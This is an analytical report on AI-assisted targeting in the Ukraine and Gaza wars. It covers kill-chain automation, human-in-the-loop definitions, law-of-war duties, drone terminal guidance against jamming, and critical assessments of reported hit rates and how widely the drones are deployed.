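# AI Autonomy in the Ukraine and Gaza Wars and the Thinning of Human Review

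## Two wars and the steps of an attack that a machine can take over

The wars in Ukraine and Gaza are the best-documented recent cases of armed forces handing parts of an attack to software during a war. In Ukraine, both armies fly drones that can steer themselves when the enemy cuts the pilot's radio link, and some drones reportedly pick their own targets. Ukrainian programs also merge reports from drones, sensors and soldiers into one picture of the battlefield. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence reportedly used software to propose people and buildings for bombing. Although the weapons and terrain have little in common, both wars raise the questions of how much a person still checks before a strike and whether war reduces that checking faster than peacetime would have.

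### The setting of each war

Since Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has been fighting a larger army. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. They repeatedly described the aim of replacing soldiers in direct combat with unmanned machines, because Ukraine cannot sustain the losses. The most common Ukrainian-built machine is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through its own camera, usually with explosives on board. By swapping parts, a crew can turn the same frame into a bomber, a scout or a relay for radio signals. A captured Russian soldier quoted in the study had seen no Ukrainian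 troops until he surrendered, "only drones". But an ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link, which both armies attack by jamming, or overwhelming a radio or satellite-navigation signal with noise. When the link fails, the pilot loses the picture and the controls, which is the main reason for putting steering software on the drone itself.

The war in Gaza began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas and other armed groups attacked southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people by Israel's count, took some 250 hostages and committed sexual violence. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and ground invasion called Operation Iron Swords. According to press figures collected in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025), by August 2024 the war had killed more than 40,000 Palestinians, wounded at least 92,401 and damaged or destroyed more than half of Gaza's buildings.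 The death toll, which has since risen, comes from Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians. Jamming mattered far less than in Ukraine. Israeli aircraft could reach almost any address in the small, crowded territory, so the pressure was to produce enough targets for them. Lavender, which lists people, and the Gospel, which lists buildings, reportedly helped do this.

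### Six steps, each of which can change hands

Soldiers call the steps that lead to a strike the "kill chain". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) lists several functions along it that a weapon can perform by itself. Six steps are enough to follow the attacks in both wars. Suppose an enemy tank is hiding at the edge of a wood, a few kilometres behind the front.

| Step | A person does it | Software does it |
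|---|---|---|
| Find | An analyst watching drone video notices tracks that lead into the trees | A program scans the video and marks vehicle-like shapes |
| Identify | The analyst decides that the shape is an enemy tank and not a tractor or a decoy | Automatic target recognition, software trained on labelled images, attaches the label "tank" |
| Propose | The analyst reports the tank to headquarters as worth a strike | A program adds the tank to a target list, ranks it and suggests a drone crew |
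| Approve | An officer checks the report and orders the strike | A drone already in the air attacks whatever matches the label |
| Guide | A pilot flies the drone into the tank by camera | The drone's computer keeps the tank in view and steers the last stretch (terminal guidance) |
| Assess | Someone watches video from a second drone and judges whether the tank is out of action | A program compares images from before and after and closes the entry or leaves it open |

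Each step in the table can be automated independently of the others. A crew can find, identify and approve a target by eye and leave only the last few hundred metres of flight to the drone's computer, which is close to what many units in Ukraine describe. Israeli insiders have described roughly this arrangement: a program finds and proposes targets, an officer approves them, and an ordinary aircraft drops an ordinary bomb. Ukraine's long-term ambition, as CSIS reconstructs it, is to automate every step except approval.

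Identifying a person also differs from identifying a tank. A tank that isn't hidden can be recognised by its appearance, but membership of an armed group is seldom visible, so software has to infer it from data about the person. As Andersin describes it, a system can label someone a fighter because he shares enough characteristics with people whom the army already counts as fighters. The result is a probability that he is one. Nobody outside the Israeli army knows exactly which data Lavender uses, though the army says that its recommendations draw on imagery, intercepted signals, human informants and open sources.

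"Delegation" here means passing one of these steps to a machine, and it can happen without any change in the rules. An officer who signs every entry on a computer's list without looking has delegated the approval, even if the form records it as his.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most of the debate classifies weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of selecting and attacking targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) distinguishes three categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but a person monitors it and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human intervention.

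These positions correspond to categories in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which has become the usual standard. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 edition used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new edition dropped "human" but defines an operator as a person. The definition includes supervised weapons, those with a human on the loop, because they too can choose and attack a target on their own.

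A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may track and identify objects, draw the operator's attention to them, time the shot and home in on the target, so long as the operator chooses the target. A drone that flies the last stretch by itself through jamming towards a tank its pilot has marked is therefore semi-autonomous. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a type of tank does not, so a drone sent out to destroy any tank of a given model would be autonomous.

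The boundary becomes unclear once the enemy moves. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis on the US law and security site Just Security, gives an example. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation.

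Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends little on its technical sophistication. Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and attacks radar transmitters, arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can reportedly run a whole mission by themselves, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to decide on each attack. That requirement came from the operating procedure rather than a technical limit.

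The directive has three limits that matter for Ukraine and Gaza. First, it governs only US forces, so it binds none of the armies in these wars. Second, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can meet this requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon, even if the weapon then operates autonomously. Third, it covers only weapon systems. Under that wording, a program that only compiles a list of people to bomb and passes it to an analyst is not an autonomous weapon, even if the analyst barely glances at the list. The term therefore excludes the software at the centre of the dispute over Gaza.

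The rule may soon change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that President Trump ordered an update by early September 2026. In August, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the Pentagon's list of directives, still showed the 2023 edition. There is no agreed international definition. At the UN weapons talks in Geneva in March 2026, states remained sharply divided over whether binding language should require human judgment and control throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

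### Why "autonomous" means so little in Ukraine

CSIS found no formal definition of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system" in Ukrainian law or policy. Ukrainian sources often call a machine "autonomous" if it is unmanned or has a single automatic function, such as navigation. But people may still control an unmanned machine. In December 2024, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without any infantry. CSIS describes this as the first fully unmanned operation of the war, but human operators controlled the robots remotely. The American military generally uses "autonomy" to mean that a system pursues its goals with little or no supervision in a complex and unpredictable environment. CSIS judged in early 2025 that autonomy in this sense had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine.

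Commercial incentives add to the confusion. Just Security warns that defence contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. So when a ministry or manufacturer announces an "autonomous" drone, it helps to ask which of the six steps the drone performs without a person.

A second question is when the last human decision occurs, meaning the latest point at which someone chooses, confirms or can still stop a strike. If a pilot steers a drone by camera into a tank, that point is an instant before the explosion. If she marks the tank and jamming then cuts the link, it is the moment she marks it, perhaps some seconds earlier. A crew that launches a drone to search an area for tanks makes its last decision at launch. By the time the drone finds something, the tank may have left and a tractor may be in its place. With a target list, the last human decision can be an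 officer's approval hours before the bomb falls, unless the aircrew can still see the target and call off the attack.

To judge how good the decision was, one has to look beyond timing to human review, the check a person makes of a proposed target before the strike. A review can take hours and draw on independent intelligence, or it can consist of one click.

### What the law of war asks of an attacker

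Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions is the fullest statement of the rules that bear on this check. Ukraine and Russia are parties to it. Israel is not, but the basic rules also bind states outside the treaty as customary law.

Distinction requires an attacker to attack only fighters and military objects. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage.

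Article 57 also requires precautions from those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Lawyers generally take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, military needs included. The law therefore sets no minimum review time, and a commander under fire may lawfully check less than one planning a strike days ahead. These duties still fall on people. An officer can use software to help meet them, but accepting its output unexamined does not show that he did what was feasible. The duty to cancel is hard to meet once the last human decision has passed, since a pilot whose link is gone can no longer turn the drone away.

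Andersin worries mainly about speed. These systems produce recommendations far faster than people can, and the steady inflow may make commanders feel they have no time to verify them. She argues that commanders must take enough time to check the targets an algorithm generates, especially in densely populated areas.

### The kinds of evidence, and where each is weak

No neutral observer has watched these systems at work from beginning to end, so the record has to be pieced together from partial sources. Journalists and analysts who visit units or interview crews provide the accounts closest to the fighting, but the army usually decides which units a visitor sees, and crews talk more readily about hits than misses. Wreckage is harder to embellish. Investigators can open a captured drone and see its camera, its processor and sometimes its code, but they usually cannot tell which functions the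 crew had switched on, and much of the analysis comes from the side the drone was attacking.

Official accounts from ministries, armies and manufacturers are useful for learning the rules. Andersin, for example, cites the Israeli army's statement that the final decision to approve an attack rests with a commander. These accounts are less useful for learning what happened on an ordinary shift, and everyone who issues them has an interest in how that work is described. Insiders have provided some of the missing detail. In the Gaza case, their testimony comes largely from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call, two independent outlets. Outsiders cannot test most of what they said, and a handful of officers may not have seen what happened in other units. Andersin bases her legal analysis on this reporting but calls it highly limited and difficult to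 verify.

Records such as orders, purchase contracts, strike counts and casualty lists provide some figures. But they rarely show whether a program proposed a given target, and the warring parties compile many of them. Controlled experiments measure how readily people accept a machine's recommendation, including when it is wrong. The volunteers often have no military training and their decisions kill nobody, so applying their error rates to wartime targeting involves a lot of guesswork.

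## Field reports: drones that steer themselves through jamming

Crews in Ukraine mostly let software steer only the last few hundred metres of a flight, or as much as two kilometres in some newer versions. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a report for a Norwegian engineering magazine, describes the same division of work. The software covers that last stretch because the radio link is most likely to fail there.

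### Why the link fails close to the target

Armies place jammers on or beside the equipment they want to protect. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of 200–300 m around valuable equipment, and larger, generator-powered ones that reach much farther. As a drone flies toward a protected tank, it gets closer to the jammer and farther from its pilot, so the jamming gets stronger and the pilot's signal gets weaker.

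In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far from a transmitter picks up a quarter of the power. Suppose a pilot stands 5 km from a tank with a jammer beside it, and the pilot and the jammer transmit at equal power. When the drone is *d* kilometres from the tank, it is 5 − *d* kilometres from the pilot, and the jammer's signal is ((5 − *d*) / *d*)² times as strong as the pilot's.

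| Drone's distance from the tank | Jammer's strength relative to the pilot's |
|---|---|
| 2.5 km | equal |
| 1 km | 16 times |
| 500 m | 81 times |
| 250 m | 361 times |
| 100 m | about 2,400 times |

Even if the pilot transmitted with 100 times the jammer's power, the jammer's signal would still be stronger within about 450 m of the tank. Real links don't follow the formula exactly, because receivers tolerate some noise, pilots can change frequency or use directional antennas, and signals usually fade faster near the ground than in open air. But the jammer still has the advantage of being next to the target while the pilot is kilometres away.

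The video picture travels the other way, from the drone to the pilot. A jammer beside the tank is about as far from the pilot's receiver as the drone is, so distance gives it no advantage there. Losing line of sight degrades the picture more than such a jammer does. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, calls the unreliable radio link by far the greatest obstacle to using these drones. A former Slovak officer, he spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in Donbas in 2024 and 2025. His team's pilots were often as much as 10 km from their drones and began to lose the signal as soon as a drone came down among trees and buildings. Some targets were out of reach because they were behind a hill.

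If a pilot's antenna is 2 m off the ground and a ridge 15 m high stands half a kilometre in front of it, the ridge blocks the direct line to everything below about 130 m at a target 5 km away. A second drone can relay the signal from above the ridge, but crews don't always have one. Jajcay's pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped inertia would carry it there after they lost the signal, which is an unreliable way to hit something as small as a doorway.

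Even a working link between drone and pilot has a delay of two to three seconds, according to CSIS. In that time, a truck moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 m. Software on the drone avoids this delay.

Crews also lose drones to their own side. In the sorties that Jajcay counted, enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the drones, unannounced Ukrainian jamming about 3 percent, and interference from other drones at least another 3 percent. A link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, connects to its pilot by satellite, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellite and break the connection just as the attack begins, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays his account from an August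 2026 Business Insider report.

### From lock to impact

Before terminal guidance takes over, a pilot flies the drone to the area and finds a target by camera. The pilot marks it on the screen, often in an enlarged window that makes it easier to identify, and switches on the lock. The software then finds the target in each new video frame, measures how far it has drifted from the aiming point and corrects the flight to bring it back. The drone can do this without knowing its own position or the target's, so the last stretch requires neither satellite navigation nor a radio link.

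The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated to CSIS a module in which one algorithm follows the target and another flies the aircraft. A neural network, a program that has learned from labelled examples, updates the target's outline as the view changes. The pilot of a drone with a comparable system, the VGI-9, can still steer it towards a weaker part of a tank while the link to the drone holds. If the link drops, the software finishes the approach alone.

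The VGI-9 also has a cruder aid for jamming that starts before the pilot has found a target. It can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed area, where the pilot regains the picture and starts searching. The pilot still has to decide what to attack after this aid has been used, whereas a lock takes effect after the pilot has decided.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes the whole sequence in combat. A surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses at Borysivka, a village on the border. Another pilot had attacked twice with ordinary FPV drones, but Russian jammers stopped both. A pilot called Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. His navigator, Bober, compared the camera picture with a digital map and agreed that they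 had the right building. Lipa threw a switch and the drone dived. It lost its signal on the way down but kept going, and video from another drone showed it exploding against an outside wall. Nobody on the Ukrainian side knew whether the strike had hurt any Russian soldiers. The target was also a stationary building, which is about the easiest kind to keep in view.

Makers have been extending the distance over which the software can do this. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, told the Times that its early modules could guide a drone over the last 400 m and that its fifth version, in summer 2025, could do so over 2,000 m. The Fourth Law says its drone can cover 500 m. These distances all let a pilot lock on from outside the reach of a jammer with a range of 200–300 m, but they help little against a large jammer that cuts the link several kilometres out, before the pilot has seen a target.

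### Holding a patch of pixels and recognising a vehicle

In the simplest kind of lock, the pilot marks a patch of the screen, and the software stores that image and looks for it in each new frame. The software doesn't classify what the patch shows, so it tracks a tank, a shed and a tree stump in the same way. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this with the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years. During a NORDA test that the Times attended, the pilot turned the drone around, and the screen briefly showed an option to lock onto the van he was sitting in.

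Software that matches a stored patch may lose a truck that drives into shade or behind trees, because the truck's colours and edges change. Software that recognises kinds of object is more likely to find the truck again, because it has learned from many images what trucks look like from different angles and in different light. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that this ability is among the biggest improvements in his product.

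This is still a narrow skill. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, lists terminal guidance and target lock among the specific, predictable tasks that a small trained model can do without much processing power or a link to a data centre. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes software that compares the camera's picture with stored examples and steers towards the match. He says it doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. If two similar trucks drive behind the same trees and one comes out, recognising it as a truck isn't enough to determine whether it's the one the pilot chose.

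Recognition software that can find a marked truck again can also be adapted to look for trucks that nobody has marked, and there are reports of drones that do so. This differs from terminal guidance as most crews describe it, in which the pilot chooses the individual vehicle before the software takes over.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a test that its reporters watched in a field outside Kyiv in October 2026. The drone was the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone with guidance that The Fourth Law had trained on hours of combat footage. A pilot with the call sign Professor flew it by control stick and selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock. Professor let go of the stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. The head of the test team, who goes by Stab,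 told NPR that these drones are hard to jam and that humans select the target.

The test shows that the lock can follow a moving car in daylight, and that the pilot needn't touch the controls after locking on. It is weaker evidence about jamming, since NPR mentions no jammer in the field. The company also picked the place, the car and the driver. The Times reported the same limits in the NORDA test. The vehicle drove slowly and alone, no branches or power lines were in the way, and the drone never lost sight of it. The driver tried for half an hour to shake off the drone and failed.

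### Hit rates, and what they rest on

The most quoted figures, from CSIS's interviews, are strike success rates of around 10 to 20 percent for drones flown by hand and around 70 to 80 percent for drones with autonomous navigation. According to the same study, one or two drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine.

If every drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate. Eight or nine drones per target therefore implies a hit rate of 11 to 13 percent, near the bottom of the 10 to 20 percent range. A rate of 70 to 80 percent implies 1.25 to 1.4 drones per target, which fits "one or two". CSIS also says that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed. That fits a starting rate of about 20 percent, but from 10 percent the gain would be seven- or eightfold.

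Individual results can differ a good deal from these averages. At a hit rate of 12.5 percent, a crew that sends eight drones still has about a one in three chance of missing with all of them. At 75 percent, a crew that sends two has a 6 percent chance of missing with both. These calculations assume that each drone's failure is independent, which is wrong when a jammer covers the target. At Borysivka the same jamming stopped two ordinary drones in a row, and a third would probably have failed too.

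How much a unit gains also depends on its pilots' skill. The CSIS study gives a success rate of 10 to 15 percent for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones, and 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled operators. If guided drones reach 70 to 80 percent whoever flies them, a beginner's success rate rises by a factor of 4.7 to 8, and an expert's by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. The larger gain for beginners may be the strongest argument for the technology in an army short of trained people. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, while Jajcay says training a highly proficient FPV pilot can take months.

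Rough agreement among the figures proves little, because an officer who believes that one drone in nine hits will also say that a target takes nine drones. CSIS reports that several people from different military organisations and companies confirmed the hit rates, but it relies on those interviews and gives no flight records. Makers have a motive to report high hit rates because they are selling a product. Soldiers who still use a guidance module after some months are likely to be the ones for whom it worked, and they may switch it on for large, clear targets that a pilot would also have been more likely to hit.

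Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed a rise from 20 to 80 percent with his product. CSIS had also interviewed him, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the same newspaper that she suspects much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones is marketing-driven.

Jajcay's figures make a useful comparison because he kept count himself and had nothing to sell. His team flew standard radio-controlled drones, and 43 percent of its sorties ended with the drone hitting the intended target and exploding. That is two to four times the rate CSIS gives for drones flown by hand. His team's rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions it had declined because of weather, faults or jamming. So part of the gap between sources may come from what each counts as an attempt.

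His numbers allow a rough estimate of how much defeating the jammers would raise the success rate. Of every 100 sorties, 43 succeeded and 31 failed because of enemy jamming. If those 31 had succeeded at the same rate as the other 69, the team would have had about 62 successes. In roughly another ten sorties, the drone reached the target but the charge failed to explode. Counting those as hits raises the figure to about 77. A rate of 70 to 80 percent is therefore believable if a "hit" means that the drone reached the target. If it means an explosion on the target, the software would also have to correct many of the pilots' errors to reach that rate. The estimate is generous in one respect, because targets with jammers are probably better defended.

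Trench Art, a military-affairs site, replied that Jajcay had been right at the time, but that the spread of terminal guidance in the following months had largely solved the jamming problem. In 2026 Zhluktenko also called target lock very useful. Others had been much less positive the year before. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the Ukrainian government's defence-technology agency Brave1, said that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, said in the same piece that drones on fibre-optic cable had proved far more effective than AI targeting. None of these sources gave a count of guided and unguided drones sent against similar targets, which would be needed to settle the matter.

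The technology can be worth buying even if it performs worse than its makers claim. Makarchuk estimated that a simple targeting system costs about $150 per drone, and Jajcay put the materials for one sortie at about $500. At those prices, the system pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by 30 percent, for example from 43 to 56 percent. The Fourth Law's module costs roughly $70, so a rise from 43 to 49 percent would be enough.

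### Where the guidance fails

The camera limits how far away a drone can reliably lock on to a target. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by Jack, said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that detection quickly becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels in size. If a wide-angle camera's picture is 700 pixels across and covers a strip 2.4 km wide at a distance of 1 km, a tank 7 m long fills two of those pixels. At 100 m it fills about 20. A pilot who locks on early avoids the jammer but gives the software very few pixels to follow, while one who waits for a clearer picture may lose the link first. Zoom and sharper cameras help, but their price is hard to justify on a drone that is used only once.

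Pilots and manufacturers disagree most about how well these systems handle moving vehicles. CSIS relays claims that the VGI-9 can strike targets moving at up to 80 km/h and that a rival system, ZIR, can strike them at up to 64 km/h. Bohdan, a drone pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly with vehicles on uneven ground. Both accounts could be true of different products or different months, and targeting is easier on a dirt road near Kyiv than in a shelled field.

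Cluttered scenery also causes errors. Heorhii Volkov commands a drone unit in the 13th Khartiia Brigade, where Lipa and Bober also serve. He said that trees confuse the software and that it can mistake a puddle with a metallic shine for a vehicle. When his unit attacked a concealed vehicle in the Kharkiv region with long-range drones, it switched on the AI only after the first hit. He found the systems most useful once a target was burning and easy to see. A captain in the same brigade told the Times that such weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control.

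Both armies also put out decoys such as inflatable tanks and dummy guns. CSIS reports that recognition software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the main obstacles to such software and says that engineers must keep retraining it. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in which drones smuggled in by truck attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, Russia repainted its aircraft and laid tyres on them, according to Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War. These changes make the aircraft a poorer match for the stored images.

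Weather can do the same. Snow makes the ground look different from what the software learned in summer, and fog hides the target from both pilot and software. At a trial that the Kyiv Independent described, a strike drone was using images from a scout aircraft to find a parked car when light rain blurred its camera. The drone wandered off course for about 20 minutes before recovering and reaching the car. The operators chose not to touch the controls, which was reasonable at a training ground.

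Some failures have no such obvious cause. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, speaking anonymously, told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. He said they missed Russian tanks in fields, for example, although the developers had trained the software on such footage. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told the same outlet that his model identifies Russian targets with more than 80 percent certainty. On his screen, vehicles in the foreground scored up to 90 percent and distant ones less. But such a percentage is usually the software's own score for how well an image fits a category. It doesn't measure how often the software is right, and it leaves out any tank the software never marked.

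With terminal guidance the pilot has already found the target, so the software's failure to detect some tanks matters less than it would for a drone that searches by itself. The result depends on whether the lock holds and where the drone hits. CSIS's interviewees spoke of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank or trench somewhere, though perhaps not where the armour is thin. A hit can therefore damage a tank without putting it out of use, so destroying a target takes more drones than hitting it does.

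Poor products have put soldiers off as much as the limits of the method have. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the drone-software company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024 and that interest had collapsed by June. He blamed a company that had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, but his account fits the complaints from units, some of which had paid for upgrades themselves.

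### What the pilot decides, and can no longer undo

Soldiers and makers mostly agree that people still choose the targets. Zhluktenko said that the systems now at the front largely keep a human in the loop. Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that a person should make the final decision, although her company also uses systems that carry out some stages on their own while an operator watches and can step in.

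CSIS adds that operators can override the automatic functions. Operators have done so in tests. In 2025 WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, watched The Fourth Law try out its system on an old Lada. The drone locked on and dived, but just before impact the operator took back control and aborted the attack so the car could be reused. NORDA's pilot did the same just before hitting the windscreen of a moving SUV. Both overrides depended on a working radio link. Jamming cuts that link, so the pilot cannot override the drone in the conditions for which the army bought the guidance.

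When an ordinary FPV drone lost its link, it usually crashed short of the target. A drone with terminal guidance continues the attack without the link. If its software switches from tracking a truck to tracking the car beside it, nobody can correct the error. If a soldier raises his hands or a civilian walks up to the vehicle, the pilot may not see it, and couldn't turn the drone away if he did.

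This is a loss compared with a piloted drone, but not with most older weapons. Nobody can call back a mortar shell, and a shell doesn't correct its course towards its target. Even a piloted drone can't be called back in the last moments of its flight if its link has a delay of two or three seconds. Terminal guidance may also spare people nearby if it hits the marked vehicle where a drone coasting on inertia would have missed. The evidence from Ukraine doesn't show whether this spares more people than the inability to call off a strike endangers, because the published hit rates don't record who else was there.

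The software also carries forward the pilot's mistakes. If the pilot takes a farmer's van for an army van, a better lock makes the drone more likely to hit the farmer. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the recognition software in these drones can tell a tank from a person, but that nobody has worked out how to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Much of the footage used to develop that software comes from cheap analogue cameras, and many pilots choose targets through the same kind of camera.

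The farther from the target a pilot locks on, the longer he is without control. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone covers 400 m in about 14 seconds and 2,000 m in 72 seconds. Someone on foot walks about 20 m in 14 seconds and about 100 m in 72 seconds, far enough to reach a vehicle that stood alone when the pilot marked it. Locking on from farther away can keep the lock clear of the jammer, but it also means the pilot's last look at the target is older when the drone arrives.

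## Procurement figures and unit accounts: how far self-steering drones have spread

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, according to CSIS, while its factories built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The use of guided drones clearly grew between those dates, but it is hard to say by how much, because CSIS gave a number of drones and the ministry gave a growth rate without a starting figure.

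### From the Lancet to the first 10,000

Russia and Ukraine have both worked on machine vision, the software behind target lock, since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Russia fielded it that year on the Lancet-3, a drone that circles over an area before diving on a target, but the system had glitches. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A month later Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, said Ukraine would soon have an equivalent, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024.

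The 10,000 drones in that year's order made up about 0.5 percent of production. Bondar of CSIS cautioned that these were only the drones that definitely used AI guidance and that the true total might be much higher (Breaking Defense, 2025). One likely reason is that crews can bolt guidance modules onto ordinary FPV drones, which the army would still record as ordinary. But an order doesn't show how many drones reached the front that year, or how often pilots used the lock.

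### Sceptics in 2025

In early June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale. It used "AI" to mean capabilities more ambitious than terminal guidance, such as drones choosing targets by themselves or coordinating with one another. But it also had doubts about terminal guidance. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked poorly on the small drones at the front. He said guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but the cameras on FPV drones couldn't recognise a target from 500 m.

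The head of another company complained in 2024 of weak guidance algorithms. He added that Russia was placing jammers along the front line as well as near likely targets, which made it hard to keep a connection after launch. Terminal guidance does not help that early in a flight.

Around the turn of 2026, Ukrainian officials said that dozens of types of guidance module were in circulation and that some were in thousands of drones, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relays a Reuters report. Those drones could still be a small share of the total. Ukraine expected to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025). If ten types of module had each gone into 5,000 drones, fewer than 2 percent of the 3 million would have had one.

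The modules already mattered a good deal to some pilots. One in the 58th Separate Rifle Brigade, call sign Mex, told Reuters that he had hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 km away and could not have reached it without the guidance.

### Medium-range drones and the claims of 2026

By mid-2026, Axe (2026) was reporting in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that FPV drones had received AI targeting on a large scale from 2025 and that medium-range strike drones had followed in 2026. These medium-range drones, which Ukrainians call "middle strike" drones, are mostly small fixed-wing aircraft that attack convoys, depots and command posts up to 200 km behind the front. Axe says tens of thousands are made each year and that, from the spring of 2026, those with AI targeting attacked Russian supply convoys relentlessly. He expects them to matter more than guided FPV drones.

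Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* relays the ministry's description of such a flight. An operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map, where the onboard computer takes over. The computer locates the drone without satellite navigation by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images. It then searches the video for shapes that match military equipment, marks a match and steers the dive.

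In early 2025, CSIS reported that Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone flew parts of its route by itself, but an operator usually flew the final approach by hand. The Lyutyi reportedly accounted for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries.

Indirect evidence also suggests that self-steering drones have become common. Russian soldiers have painted zebra stripes on vehicles, which experts believe are meant to confuse recognition software. The soldiers would be unlikely to bother if they rarely met such drones, although a few photographs don't show how many vehicles have stripes.

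The main assessments differ in date, but also in the kind of evidence behind them.

| Date | Source | Assessment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | CSIS | 10,000 guided drones ordered in 2024, about 0.5 percent of production | A purchase figure, probably a minimum |
| June 2025 | Institute for the Study of War | Neither army uses AI drones at scale | Public statements, combat footage and press reports |
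| July 2026 | Axe | Large-scale use on FPV drones from 2025 and on medium-range drones from 2026 | A reporter's impression, with no count of guided drones |
| September 2026 | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | Successful AI-guided strikes up tenfold since the start of the year | Presumably a count, but the ministry released only the ratio |

The Institute for the Study of War and Axe don't necessarily contradict each other. Use may have spread in the second half of 2025. Tens of thousands of guided drones would also seem like many to a reporter but still be a small part of an arsenal of millions.

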